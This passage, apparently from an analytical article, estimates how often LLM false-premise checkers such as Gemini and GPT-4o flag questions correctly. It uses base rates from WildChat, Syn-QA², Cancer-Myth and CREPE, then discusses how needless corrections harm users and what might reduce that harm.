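This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that wrong rejections are independent. If they cluster in a few questions, the share of questions that pass could in principle rise as high as 90%. Ordinary assumptions are also easier to check than those in Syn-QA². Few checkers would dispute, for example, that the San Andreas Fault is a geological feature. GPT-4o still wrongly flagged an estimated quarter of the sound questions in (QA)², a rate that would give many people a correction they did not need. With 4.7 assumptions per question and independent errors, that corresponds to accepting about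 94% of the true assumptions.

### How often would a flag be right?

The answer depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues estimated the rate at 13% using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They drew 500 messages ending in a question mark, and one of them went through these until they had labelled 100. Other annotators then labelled the same 100 questions and agreed on 85%.

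That leaves 15 disagreements in a sample with about 13 false-premise questions. If both rounds of labelling found false premises in about 13% of questions, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.34, far below the values for the graders in Wang and Blanco's study. The annotators also discarded questions they could not judge without specialist knowledge, and false premises may be more common among those. The estimated rate of false premises is therefore only a reasonable guess for everyday chat.

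If 1,000 questions each contain one premise and 130 of those premises are false, a checker with Gemini's rates on Syn-QA² would catch 93.7% of the false ones, or about 122. It would also reject 23.7% of the 870 true ones, or about 206. Only 122 of the 328 flags (37%) would be correct, so most corrections would go to people whose premise was true.

The share changes a lot with the assumed frequency. The table below shows the same calculation for other frequencies and for Gemini's rates on Cancer-Myth with web search.

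| Questions with a false premise | Flags that are right, Syn-QA² rates | Flags that are right, Cancer-Myth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26% | 11% |
| 13% | 37% | 17% |
| 21% | 51% | 27% |
| 25% | 57% | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 58% |

The last row shows why test sets split evenly between sound and false-premise questions greatly overstate how reliable a model's flags are. If 13% of questions had a false premise and each question had 4.7 assumptions instead of one, only about 17% of flags would be right. This assumes that errors are independent and that each false-premise question has one false assumption.

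The results for whole replies to Reddit questions are much better. With web search and splitting, Gemini corrected 73% of the false premises in CREPE and challenged about 4% of the sound questions. If 13% of questions had false premises, nearly three quarters of its corrections would be justified. But when Gemini answered directly, it corrected almost as many false premises and challenged almost no sound questions.

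Wang and colleagues use the 13% to combine their grades into one score. If *V*_F is the average grade on false-premise questions and *V*_T the average on sound ones, the score is

0.13 × *V*_F + 0.87 × *V*_T.

They report that answering directly is the best method by this measure, but for Gemini on Cancer-Myth it ties with the prompt tuned on both kinds of question. Both score 4.65 out of 5, averaged over the four evidence settings.

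The formula also gives a missed false premise no more weight than a needless correction. That is hard to defend when someone believes their mother's lymphoma can't be treated, because she could go without treatment if the model doesn't correct them. Anyone who gives missed false premises even slightly more weight should prefer the tuned prompt to a direct answer.

### What could reduce the harm?

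Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where people asking questions know less. Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the patient questions they collected. These assumptions depended heavily on how wrong the patient's earlier questions had been, so a follow-up question may deserve more suspicion than an opening one. A flag is more likely to be right when false premises are more common, but the checkers also did worse on medical premises. At Gemini's Cancer-Myth rates, a flag would be more likely right than wrong only if more than about 42% of questions contained false premises.

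Better search might help, but the experiments only partly tested it. The small models could use only Wikipedia pages and the sources supplied with each dataset, which Wang and colleagues say may understate what the models could do. Gemini did better with web search than with retrieved passages on both sets of premises, but on Cancer-Myth it did no better with web search than with no evidence. Better search will not fix a checker that marks an assumption false because it found no confirmation. A third mark for "could not verify" would address that more directly, provided that the AND rule did not count it as false.

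A list of marked assumptions also makes a wrong rejection easier to see. If someone asks when the San Andreas Fault last caused a major earthquake, and the list marks "The San Andreas Fault has caused major earthquakes" as false, a reader who knows about the 1906 San Francisco earthquake can dismiss that item and keep the rest. Users of Wang and colleagues' system couldn't do this, because it passed the rejected premises to the model with an instruction to correct them. When a premise was wrongly rejected, the model wrote a confident paragraph correcting a true statement.

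The list helps only readers who know enough to disagree with it. The couple whose oncologist recommended ending the pregnancy could see which premise the checker had rejected, but they would not know whether the checker or the doctor was right.
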